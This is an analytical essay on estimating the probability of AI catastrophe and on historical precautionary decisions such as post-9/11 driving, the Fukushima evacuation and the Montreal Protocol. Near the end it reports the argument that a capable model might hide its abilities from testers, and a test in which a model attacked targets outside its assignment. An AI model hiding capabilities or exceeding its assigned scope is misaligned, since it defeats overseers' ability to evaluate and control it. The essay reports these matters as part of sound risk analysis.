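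The discussions did clarify why the two groups disagreed. The concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually happen slowly. The groups' estimates for the distant future were much closer. For a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about what will happen this century.

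AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. Their median estimate of the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 per cent. Another group of respondents was asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The second outcome is only one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. Naming a cause may have made respondents think harder about the danger, or they may have given round numbers to mean little more than "unlikely but possible".

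Only about 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. Averaging thousands of answers would not correct for such a bias, or for any mistaken assumption that most respondents shared.

### Multiplying the chances that barriers fail

Estimating a large question directly is hard, so some researchers divide it into smaller ones. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, list four barriers that could save humanity:

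- **Technical limits.** Scientists never find out how to build extremely powerful AI.
- **A ban.** Humanity stops research that would lead to such systems.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so

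P(destruction) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄,

where f₁ is the chance that technical limits fail, f₂ the chance that a ban fails if technical limits have failed, and so on. It is like tossing up to four biased coins, where a single head saves everyone. Here are some of the combinations the three philosophers consider:

| Outlook | Technical limits fail | Ban fails | Alignment fails | Oversight fails | Humanity destroyed |
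|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Hopeful about alignment | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22% |
| Hopeful about a ban | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 48% |
| Pessimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 66% |

The pessimist's probability of failure for each barrier is nine times the strong optimist's, so across four barriers the pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times as high. People who differ moderately about each barrier can therefore give very different estimates of the probability of destruction.

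Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider strong optimism unjustified because every barrier to catastrophe faces a serious difficulty. Technical limits would have to hold despite the money and talent going into AI, and a ban would need the agreement of countries that want AI's benefits. Alignment is difficult because powerful systems might compete with people for resources, and oversight would have to become more reliable as the systems became more powerful. They also argue that anyone who puts the probability of catastrophe below 5 per cent has to be quite confident in some of these barriers. If there is a 20 per cent chance that neither technical limits nor a ban will stop extremely powerful AI, then alignment or oversight must have at least a 75 per cent chance of working in that case.

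The moderate optimist's 6 per cent is close to the 5 per cent in the AI Impacts survey and the experts' 3 per cent in the tournament, but the estimates don't confirm one another because the questions were different. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's 6 per cent covers a few thousand years and includes extinction, a drastic fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

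### Barriers that fail together

Cappelen and his co-authors argue that the difficulties facing the four barriers are independent. If they aren't, someone who estimates each barrier separately will get the total wrong. Suppose that rivalry between AI companies will be either fierce or mild, with equal probability. If it is fierce, a ban, alignment and oversight each have a 0.9 chance of failing, and if it is mild, each has a 0.1 chance. Each of the three then has an overall chance of failure of 0.5. But the chance that all three fail is

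0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365,

compared with 0.125 if they were independent. With a 0.5 chance that technical limits fail, the probability of destruction is 18 per cent, not 6. The formula still works if the estimator enters 0.5, 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89, since each failure makes it more likely that rivalry is fierce. But few people could supply the last two figures by intuition.

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) gives another reason for dependence. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. If half the promising methods of oversight rely on AI in this way, the chance that oversight succeeds once alignment has failed falls from 50 to 25 per cent. This raises the moderate optimist's total from 6.25 to 9.4 per cent. Grossi gets 10.4 per cent by adding a third kind of oversight, which depends on a ban.

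Both of Grossi's figures come from treating the kinds of oversight as equally likely to work. This is the principle of indifference. The council also used it, and its probability of a surge changed when it divided the possibilities differently. Grossi's numbers therefore deserve little weight, though he is right that 50 per cent is a poor default for a barrier that may rely on another that has already failed.

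Grossi also points out that trying one barrier may weaken another. If governments attempt a ban and it fails, they may face powerful AI after years without funding for safety research. He compares this with nuclear power, where accidents discouraged investment and may have delayed safer reactors.

### Missing barriers and slow harm

Other objections suggest that the method overestimates the probability of destruction. *AI Survival Stories* lists four ways to survive, but there may be more. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025) argues that the method partly neglects futures with many superhuman AI systems, where humanity might survive even if all four fail, for instance because the systems keep one another in check.

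Grossi shows that if the moderate optimist adds one unknown barrier with a 50 per cent chance of working, her estimated probability of catastrophe halves to about 3 per cent. Four such barriers would lower it to 0.4 per cent, close to the superforecasters' median, but nobody can say how many to add.

Another objection concerns the kind of danger. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, distinguishes decisive risks, in which a sudden event destroys humanity, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Banks can run down their reserves for years without much trouble because they can borrow from each other, but then one shock makes many fail together.

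If the danger is accumulative, technical limits on how powerful AI can become may not prevent a catastrophe. Armies, markets and governments could become fragile if they all came to depend on AI, even if it were no more powerful than today's. A ban would also be harder to achieve. Cappelen and his co-authors expect a ban to come mainly after an alarming accident, and a slow loss of resilience might not cause such an accident until it was too late. Vredenburgh recommends something like the stress tests that central banks use to find out whether banks could survive a shock. She also says that a future in which people survive with miserably low well-being should count as a catastrophe.

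Her argument also affects the precautionary principle. Suppose that each of 100 new AI systems adds a 0.05 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a regulator forbids anything with a chance above 1 per cent. Judging the systems one at a time, the regulator would approve them all, although together they carry a risk of about 4.9 per cent, which is high enough to forbid the whole series. The principle includes no rule for whether to judge the systems separately or together, and Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take the longer view.

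### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these estimates is good enough for public policy. They accept that forecasting the danger may be useful to researchers and private companies. But they argue that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that a forecaster could justify a probability in only three ways.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, as car insurers do. Researchers have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these is much help in predicting whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters could instead use a well-supported theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, which they have never seen hit the Earth, because they know how the frequency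 of impacts falls with size. Nobody has a similar theory of AI, so forecasters must rely on personal judgement. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that tournament forecasters gave, they found the sort of speculation that anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of skill at predicting rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they predict. One always reports it exactly. The other does the same, except that she reports 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95 per cent sure that the more accurate one scored higher. That figure is for the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability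 a forecaster gave to what happened.

The example may overstate the difficulty, because the two forecasters predict different events and most of them are not rare. If both predicted the same events, all with true probabilities below 1 per cent, about a thousand events would be enough. Researchers could therefore learn something about who exaggerates small risks, but they would still have to assume that someone who is good at estimating the risk of rare floods or plane crashes is also good at estimating the danger from AI.

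Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and worried people are more likely to take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of zero also incurs an infinite penalty if the event happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the high end of her range. These are good reasons for suspicion, but they don't show how large the exaggeration is. There may also be pressures to give low estimates, such as an expert's wish to avoid looking like a crank.

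One reply is that governments cannot wait for better numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), written before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise, contested probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgements, because doing nothing is also one of the options. If a government refuses to estimate the danger and leaves its rules unchanged, those rules still govern how companies may develop AI. Phillips-Robins made a similar point.

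Even without a reliable estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, officials can often judge a policy by asking how likely the catastrophe would have to be for the policy to be worthwhile. Suppose a rule would cost $20 billion a year and reduce the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. It breaks even when the yearly probability of the catastrophe is 2 per cent, because 0.1 × 0.02 × $10 trillion is $20 billion. Officials can then argue about whether the probability is above or below 2 per cent, which is easier to explain to the public than an exact figure. They still need evidence that the rule would reduce the risk by a tenth.

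*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that estimating risk is useful even when the results are poor, because it shows which step in a chain of events contributes most to the danger and where better evidence would help. It also warns that people tend to trust an estimate too much just because it is a number.

### Belief and plausibility

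Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks part of the problem is that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. He gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, and asks how likely you are to roll a star.

If the three unseen sides are like the three you have seen, the probability of a star is 1/3. But you know of only one star on the six sides, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls the belief. You also know that two sides have no star, which leaves four that could have one, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility measures your ignorance. If you looked at the other three sides, both figures would equal the probability.

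He proposes that experts give three numbers that add up to 1, written [C, N, I]. C is their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N their certainty that it won't, and I their ignorance. For stars on the die, the numbers are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Then

- belief = C
- plausibility = C + I = 1 − N
- probability = C / (C + N).

Now suppose that two experts both say the probability of an AI catastrophe is 0.25. Lohn shows that they may mean very different things:

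| Expert's numbers | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

The first expert thinks she has all the evidence she needs, and it favours safety by three to one. Her uncertainty is like that of a gambler who knows the odds, so a policymaker would gain little by paying for more research before acting. The second expert has almost no evidence. It also favours safety by three to one, but it rules out almost nothing. More research could change her answer completely, so a policymaker might look for precautions that keep options open while the research continues.

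The second expert's 0.25 also depends heavily on the formula's assumption that the missing evidence would divide in the same way as the tiny amount she has. If she divided her ignorance equally between catastrophe and safety instead, her probability would be 0.001 + 0.498 = 0.499, while the first expert's would still be 0.25.

Lohn uses the same method to suggest a possible explanation for the 250-fold disagreement in the institute's study. A sceptic with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would give a probability of 0.001, and a concerned expert with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would give 0.25. Both find the case for a catastrophe equally strong, but they disagree about the case against it and about how much is unknown. Lohn does not claim that the real groups thought this way. Their stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the case for a catastrophe, but the study did not include the questions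 that would settle this.

Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose one expert assigns a belief of 15 per cent to a catastrophe and another assigns 20 per cent. If their evidence is independent and both are ignorant about the rest, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32, or 32 per cent. If both assign the rest to no catastrophe, the combined belief is only 3 or 4 per cent, depending on the rule. Experts on AI have mostly read the same papers, so their evidence is not independent. For such cases, Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging, which gives about 17 per cent if both experts assign the rest to no catastrophe.

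Lohn accepts that the rules can produce strange results and that belief and plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". They may even be less accurate than probabilities because forecasters have had less practice with them. He mainly wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence for the danger is and how strong the evidence against it is.

Those questions seem worth asking even if nobody does the calculations. But plausibility alone would be a bad guide to action, because anything we know nothing about has a plausibility of 1. A mugger's spell would be as plausible as an engineered pandemic if we had no evidence against either. Lohn expects large plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policies on AI. Before adopting a costly policy, a government should also want some belief that the catastrophe will happen, or at least a credible account of how it would.

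### Separating the story from the price

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) aim to find such accounts. They think analysts' main problem with AI is that they have not imagined many of the things that could go wrong, and so cannot assign them probabilities. People also tend to assume that the worst past event is the worst that can happen.

Their model is a scenario that the US government set for insurers. A car bomb with 100 pounds of explosive and a large amount of radioactive caesium goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning, with a light wind from the south-west. No such attack has happened. The insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. With these details, they could look up which buildings they insured downwind.

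Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI, but with two separate groups. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. Insurance underwriters, who price risks, then estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost, taking account of any real events. The agency combines their figures with earlier ones, publishes the story and the new estimate, and writes another story.

Suppose the underwriters decide that one scenario has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, and another a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $2 trillion. The expected losses are $0.5 billion and $2 billion a year. An analyst who used only past events would estimate both at zero.

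The separation matters because a good story can make an event seem more likely than it is. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less probable. For example, a bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta is less likely than a bomb somewhere in the city. A writer who has spent weeks on a frightening story is also a poor judge of its probability. The arrangement would therefore let people use fear to find dangers to investigate, but not to estimate how likely those dangers are.

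Touzet and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite, which is to integrate scenarios and estimates tightly. They worry that people who estimate each step separately will overlook how one step affects the next, for example when barriers fail together. The two proposals are compatible if the writers clearly set out the causes and order of events, and the underwriters question them about these but still decide the numbers on their own.

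The harder problem is that *Dark Speculation* asks insurers for the probability of a disaster as well as the losses it would cause. The American exercise asked only for the losses if the attack happened, which insurers could work out from their own policies. Underwriters are usually careful about probabilities because they lose money when they are wrong, but they would not have that incentive with human extinction, since nobody would be left to collect on a policy. The method should work better for disasters that leave insurers in business.

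### Have forecasters underestimated AI?

The 2022 tournament also included questions about the near future, so the institute could later check some of the answers. Forecasters estimated how likely various scores were on three standard tests of AI systems, and how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. That happened in July 2025. The table shows the average probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred.

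| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse on every question. Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys also revised their expectations, giving even odds in 2022 that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060, and moving that date to 2047 a year later.

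Rapid progress bears mainly on the first of the four barriers, technical limits, so it gives only limited reason to think the danger is greater than forecasters thought, even though the experts were both more accurate and more worried. If the moderate optimist becomes certain that technical limits will fail, her probability of destruction rises from 6.25 to 12.5 per cent. It would rise further only if she also became more pessimistic about a ban, alignment or oversight.

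Faster progress might be a reason for such pessimism, because it leaves less time to make laws and test safeguards. It might also help, by giving safety researchers better tools or alarming governments into acting sooner. A mathematics test provides little evidence about which effect is stronger. But the forecasters' errors are a strong reason not to dismiss the danger only because one expects powerful AI to be a long way off.

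### Public fear of AI

In Pew Research Center surveys published in 2025, 51 per cent of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15 per cent of AI experts. Much of this concern is about jobs and false information rather than extinction.

In 2023, 46 per cent of Americans surveyed by YouGov said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Two years later the figure was 43 per cent, although AI systems had become much more capable. People may have had other reasons to feel calmer, such as two more years of using AI without a disaster. Respondents can also say they are concerned without having to do anything about it.

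Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether frightening news changes what people worry about. In experiments with 10,800 people, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more than catastrophe did. Part of the public's fear therefore seems to depend on what people have recently read, even though a headline contains little evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

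The public's stated probabilities are even less stable. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute found that when they asked for the chance of extinction from AI as a percentage, the typical answer was about 5 per cent. When they gave examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds such as "1 in 1,000", the typical answer fell to well below one in a million. The form of a question is unlikely to change anyone's fear of AI that much. Many people probably have a feeling about the danger but no particular probability in mind, and choose a number that seems to fit the scale they are given.

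This suggests that fear of AI does not closely follow stated probabilities, but it does not show how people would respond to a probability they trusted. Researchers could test this directly by telling different groups that experts put the danger at 0.4, 3 or 25 per cent, then asking how worried they were and how much extra tax they would pay to reduce it. If the answers hardly differed between groups, people might be neglecting probability, as the students did with electric shocks, or they might have heard how much experts disagree and decided not to rely on any one figure.

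## Records of decisions taken before the danger was known

Past decisions show how people responded to a danger, rather than what they say about it in surveys. Researchers have sometimes estimated how many deaths those responses caused. The estimates tend to be one-sided, because official statistics include the deaths a precaution caused but not the deaths it prevented.

### Driving instead of flying

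On 11 September 2001 terrorists hijacked four American airliners and killed about 3,000 people, including 256 passengers. In the following weeks the public could not know whether there would be more hijackings, but they could have found out how safe flying had been until then. According to Gigerenzer's *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), a nonstop flight carried about the same risk of death as driving 12 miles. On that figure, driving 300 miles was about 25 times as dangerous as flying nonstop. A traveller with no idea of the chance of another hijacking could still have asked whether flying had become 25 times as dangerous as before.

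Airline passengers travelled 20 per cent fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, and 12 per cent fewer in December. Gigerenzer estimated how many people died because they drove instead of flying. His baseline was the average number of fatal crashes in each month from 1996 to 2000, plus nine a month because 2001 had been slightly worse than average even before the attacks. In the 12 months after the attacks, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that makes 1,595 deaths, about six times the number of passengers killed on the planes. Driving had increased most on rural interstate highways, where people make long journeys, and both traffic and crashes returned to normal after about a year.

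Other researchers reached quite different totals. Gigerenzer first estimated 353 extra deaths for the last three months of 2001. Sivak and Flannagan, in *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying*, projected the trend from earlier in the year and estimated 1,018 for the same months. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, allowed for weather and road conditions as well as trends, and estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 altogether.

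Su and colleagues doubted that people had switched to driving at all. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) explains that Americans had driven about 2.9 per cent more each year since 1970, so the increase in late 2001 was normal. Su's team found more road deaths only in the north-east, near the attacks, and suggested that stress had made people drive worse. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied with figures for each state. Monthly driving rose by an average of 27 miles per person in late 2001, compared with 10 miles in the same months of earlier years. Deaths rose most where driving rose most, whether or not the state was near New York. This makes the switch to driving the better explanation, though the number of deaths remains uncertain.

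Fear had different results elsewhere. After bombs on Madrid's trains killed about 200 people in 2004, Spaniards travelled less by train for two months but did not drive more, and road deaths fell. After the London bombings of July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1 per cent fewer underground journeys than expected and 10.6 per cent more cycling on the main roads. There were 214 more cycling casualties than expected in the second half of the year, including about one death if the usual proportion were fatal, but no increase in car casualties. The harm that fear did therefore depended heavily on how dangerous the available alternative was.

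The Americans who drove were not following maximin, since the worst outcome of either journey is death. Some may have wanted to avoid delays at airports. Others seem to have avoided the more frightening death without considering how likely each was, which Sunstein called probability neglect.

### Leaving Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and several melted down. The next day the government ordered everyone within 20 km to leave. It told people between 20 and 30 km away to stay indoors. Nobody knew how much more radiation would escape, and there was no plan for evacuating hospitals after such a large release. *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* (Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 patients from three hospitals died immediately after evacuation,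 and another 17 within three months.

Nursing homes in the city of Minamisoma were in the outer zone, so they did not have to evacuate. They all did so within two weeks because of fears about radiation and further trouble at the plant, and because medicines were short. Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher…?*, studied 191 residents and 184 staff at three of these homes. They compared the loss of life expectancy from the rapid evacuation with the loss that radiation would have caused under other plans.

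| Scenario | Cause of the loss | Life expectancy lost, in person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Leave on 22 March, as happened | Evacuation (residents only) | 11,000 |
| Wait until 20 June, when other homes could be ready | Radiation | 27 |
| Stay and receive 20 millisieverts in the first year | Radiation | 1,100 |
| Stay and receive 100 millisieverts in the first year | Radiation | 5,800 |

The rapid evacuation shortened residents' lives by about 58 days on average. Waiting three months would have exposed residents and staff to enough radiation to shorten their lives by less than two hours each. Even in the worst radiation scenario, the group would have lost only about half as much life as it did by leaving.

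A study described in *Public health after a nuclear disaster* supports the same conclusion. It followed 1,215 elderly people from care homes and found that evacuees had 3.37 times the risk of death of those who stayed, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 6.8.

But the homes could not simply have waited. Matsumoto and colleagues note that some hospitals in the outer zone tried to stay, ran out of staff and supplies, and had to leave in a hurry. So fear of radiation did not cause all the deaths, and better preparation might have saved more people than calmer managers would have.

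The radiation also looks less threatening in hindsight than it did in March 2011. Fukushima Prefecture's *An Overview of Fukushima Health Management Survey* (2026) gives estimated external doses for 467,730 residents over the four months after the accident. The dose was below 5 millisieverts for 99.8 per cent of them, and the highest was 25. These doses were low partly because people left the most contaminated areas and partly because the wind carried much of the radiation out to sea. The officials who drew the 20 km line could not count on the wind. Their order for the area closest to the plant is easier to defend than the sudden removal of frail people from homes further away, because anyone who cared for those people already knew well that moving them was dangerous.

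### Closing the reactors

Japan then shut down its other nuclear plants, first those in earthquake-prone areas and then, as public concern grew, the rest. By May 2012 none was running. This was much closer to the strong form of the precautionary principle, because the government stopped all nuclear power generation without showing that each reactor was dangerous.

Power companies replaced the lost electricity with imported fuel and raised their prices by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, used the differences between regions to estimate the effects. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which have 28 per cent of the population. If the rest of the country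 was affected equally, there were about 4,600 extra deaths nationwide.

Neidell and colleagues compared the 1,280 deaths with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, and concluded that the shutdown had probably killed more people than the accident. This comparison does not appear in the abstract of the published version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021). The deaths from the shutdown should instead be compared with the deaths that future accidents would have caused if the reactors had kept running, because the shutdown could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened.

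He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, estimate a much higher death toll. The government asked regions to cut their summer electricity use by up to 15 per cent and told households to set their air conditioners no lower than 28°C. He and Tanaka found that deaths on very hot days rose more in regions with higher targets, and that the campaigns could have led to nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year. They attribute only 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in electricity use to higher prices. That may explain why Neidell's team, which studied prices alone, found extra deaths in winter but not in summer. The two estimates still differ too much for either to be taken as exact.

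We can use either estimate to work out how dangerous the reactors would have had to be to justify closing them. Suppose the government feared an accident that would kill 100,000 people. To prevent more deaths than it caused, the shutdown would have had to lower the chance of such an accident over four years by more than about 4.6 percentage points on Neidell's figures, or about 31 on He and Tanaka's. If the feared accident were only as deadly as Fukushima, the reactors would have had to cause more than three such accidents in four years, even on the lower estimate.

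This leaves out pollution from the extra fuel, which would strengthen the case against the shutdown, and the homes and farmland lost in an accident, which would weaken it. It also attributes the whole power shortage to the shutdown, although the tsunami had already disabled some plants. Still, a government could have closed the reactors most exposed to earthquakes and tsunamis, kept others open, and told elderly people to use their air conditioners.

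### The Montreal Protocol

Early action has a much better reputation in the case of the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985, but researchers had not yet established that CFCs were the cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The American chemical company DuPont told Congress that year that the science was not conclusive, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, agreed that the evidence was incomplete, and told the Senate that the treaty had imposed large short-term costs to protect people against "speculative future dangers" (Benedick 2005).

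People often cite the treaty as a success for the precautionary principle, but expected value also favoured it. The National Security Archive (2024) published White House documents showing that President Reagan's economists had found that doing nothing would cost far more than banning the main chemicals. Reagan overruled members of his Cabinet to support the treaty. An official could therefore support it either to avoid the worst case or to get the best expected result.

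The treaty also let governments adjust the limits as they learned more. At first it required richer countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments agreed on a complete phase-out in 1990, when the evidence was stronger. If the chemists had been wrong, governments could have relaxed the limits after losing some money, but if the chemists were right and nobody had acted, the ozone layer would have taken decades to recover.

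IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits the ozone treaties with helping to prevent two million cases of skin cancer a year. That figure comes from modelling a world in which CFC use continued. It is more trustworthy than most such figures because scientists have since confirmed the chemistry and measured the ozone, but nobody can identify the people who were spared.

### Counting false alarms

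A few famous cases cannot show how often precautions turn out to be unnecessary. In 2001 the European Environment Agency, which advises the European Union, published a collection of case studies about dangers that governments had recognised too late, such as asbestos. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency also looked for unnecessary precautions but found no case strong enough to include. Critics could fairly say that a book of ignored warnings was bound to favour precaution.

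The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2013, examined 88 cases in which someone had claimed that a government had regulated something harmless. It found only four clear false alarms, which Irish Environment lists as swine flu in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against swine flu in 1976, but the epidemic never came. In about 30 of the other cases, the danger was real. The rest were still undecided or had problems with how people had defined the risk. The agency concluded that "fear of false positives is misplaced".

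Four of the 88 cases, or 4.5 per cent, were false alarms, but only about 34 of the 88 have a clear answer, and among those the rate is 12 per cent. Neither figure can be taken as the rate at which precautions in general prove unnecessary, because critics chose the 88 cases and nobody knows how well they represent all the precautions governments have taken. The count does show that critics often call a danger imaginary when it is real or still in doubt.

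It provides less evidence about whether the precautions did more good than harm. Closing Japan's reactors may have killed more people than it saved, yet it would not count as a false alarm, because nuclear accidents do happen. A precaution may also have been sensible even if the danger never appeared, as with a flood barrier that never faces a storm surge.

Suppose governments face 100 possible dangers, of which ten are real. Each precaution costs 1 million and prevents 20 million of damage if the danger is real. Taking all 100 precautions costs 100 million and prevents 200 million of damage, so governments should take them. But if they do, no disasters happen, and a critic can point to 100 expenses with no visible benefit. If governments take no precautions, there are ten disasters. A historian who studies those ten will find an early warning in each and may conclude that precautions are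 always worth the cost. Both the critic and the historian need to know how many of the 100 dangers were real, and neither can learn this from the cases they have.

Sometimes it is impossible to tell, even years later, whether a warning was a false alarm. The agency included the Millennium Bug, a fault that people feared would make computers fail on 1 January 2000, among possible false alarms for future study. Programmers spent years correcting it, and little went wrong. That could mean the danger was exaggerated or that the repairs worked. Countries or companies that made fewer repairs offer some comparison, but no such comparison exists for a danger to the whole world.

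### The first nuclear test

The closest precedent for a decision about human extinction comes from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Some of its physicists wondered whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could fuse nitrogen in the air, releasing enough energy to heat the surrounding air until the whole atmosphere burned. Most of them thought this very unlikely, but three were asked to look more closely because the stakes were so high, as Häggström (2025) recounts in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*.

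The calculation compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. If the air always lost energy faster than fusion supplied it, the reaction would die out. The physicists found that the air lost energy faster at every temperature they considered. But they ended their report by saying that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable".

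The project tested the bomb in July 1945, but the written report is dated 1946. Its last sentence shows that experts still saw room for doubt a year after the atmosphere had failed to ignite, when more powerful bombs were already in prospect. It does not show exactly what the people in charge had heard before the test.

Under maximin, the project should have cancelled the test, unless its leaders thought another country would run the same test anyway. A calculation of expected value would have needed a probability. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a one in a million chance of ignition would have meant 2,300 expected deaths, which the leaders might have weighed against the lives they hoped to save by ending the war. In effect they used a third rule, which was to go ahead once a well-supported theory had made the danger seem small enough to ignore.

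We now know that ignition was impossible, but the outcome is no evidence that they decided well. If they had been wrong, nobody would have been left to criticise them. Their best defence is the calculation, which relied on physics that other scientists could check and made generous assumptions in favour of ignition.

Häggström sees a parallel with OpenAI's release of the AI model GPT-4 in 2023. In its technical report, the company wrote that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources without human help, and that further research was needed. The wording is similar, but the evidence was weaker, because OpenAI had test results but no theory that ruled the danger out. Häggström points out that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities from the testers.

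### "Cannot rule out"

AI developers faced such choices several times within a few months in 2026. OpenAI's safety policy sorts dangerous abilities into levels, the highest being Critical, and limits what the company may do with a model at each level. In August, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached that level in cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI formally placed the model at the Critical level on 1 September. The company began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers may use the model's full abilities.

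"Cannot rule out" is a test of plausibility in Lohn's sense, because a danger meets it if the evidence doesn't exclude it, however unlikely it is. An expected value calculation would also require an estimate of how much release raises the chance of an attack. Suppose unrestricted release would bring $2 billion in benefits, including better defences against hackers, and the feared attack would do $500 billion of damage. Release would then be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of an attack by less than 0.4 percentage points. OpenAI could restrict the model without deciding whether the increase was 0.04 or 4 percentage points.

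If testing can never exclude a dangerous ability, as Häggström argues, a strict version of this rule would restrict every model. OpenAI applied it more reasonably. Astra was already very good at finding weaknesses in software, so there was positive evidence for the danger as well as a lack of evidence against it. The restriction also covered one kind of request and left most of the model's uses available, and OpenAI could lift it later.

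Later tests supported the company's caution. The UK's AI Security Institute ran an early version of Astra in a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model.

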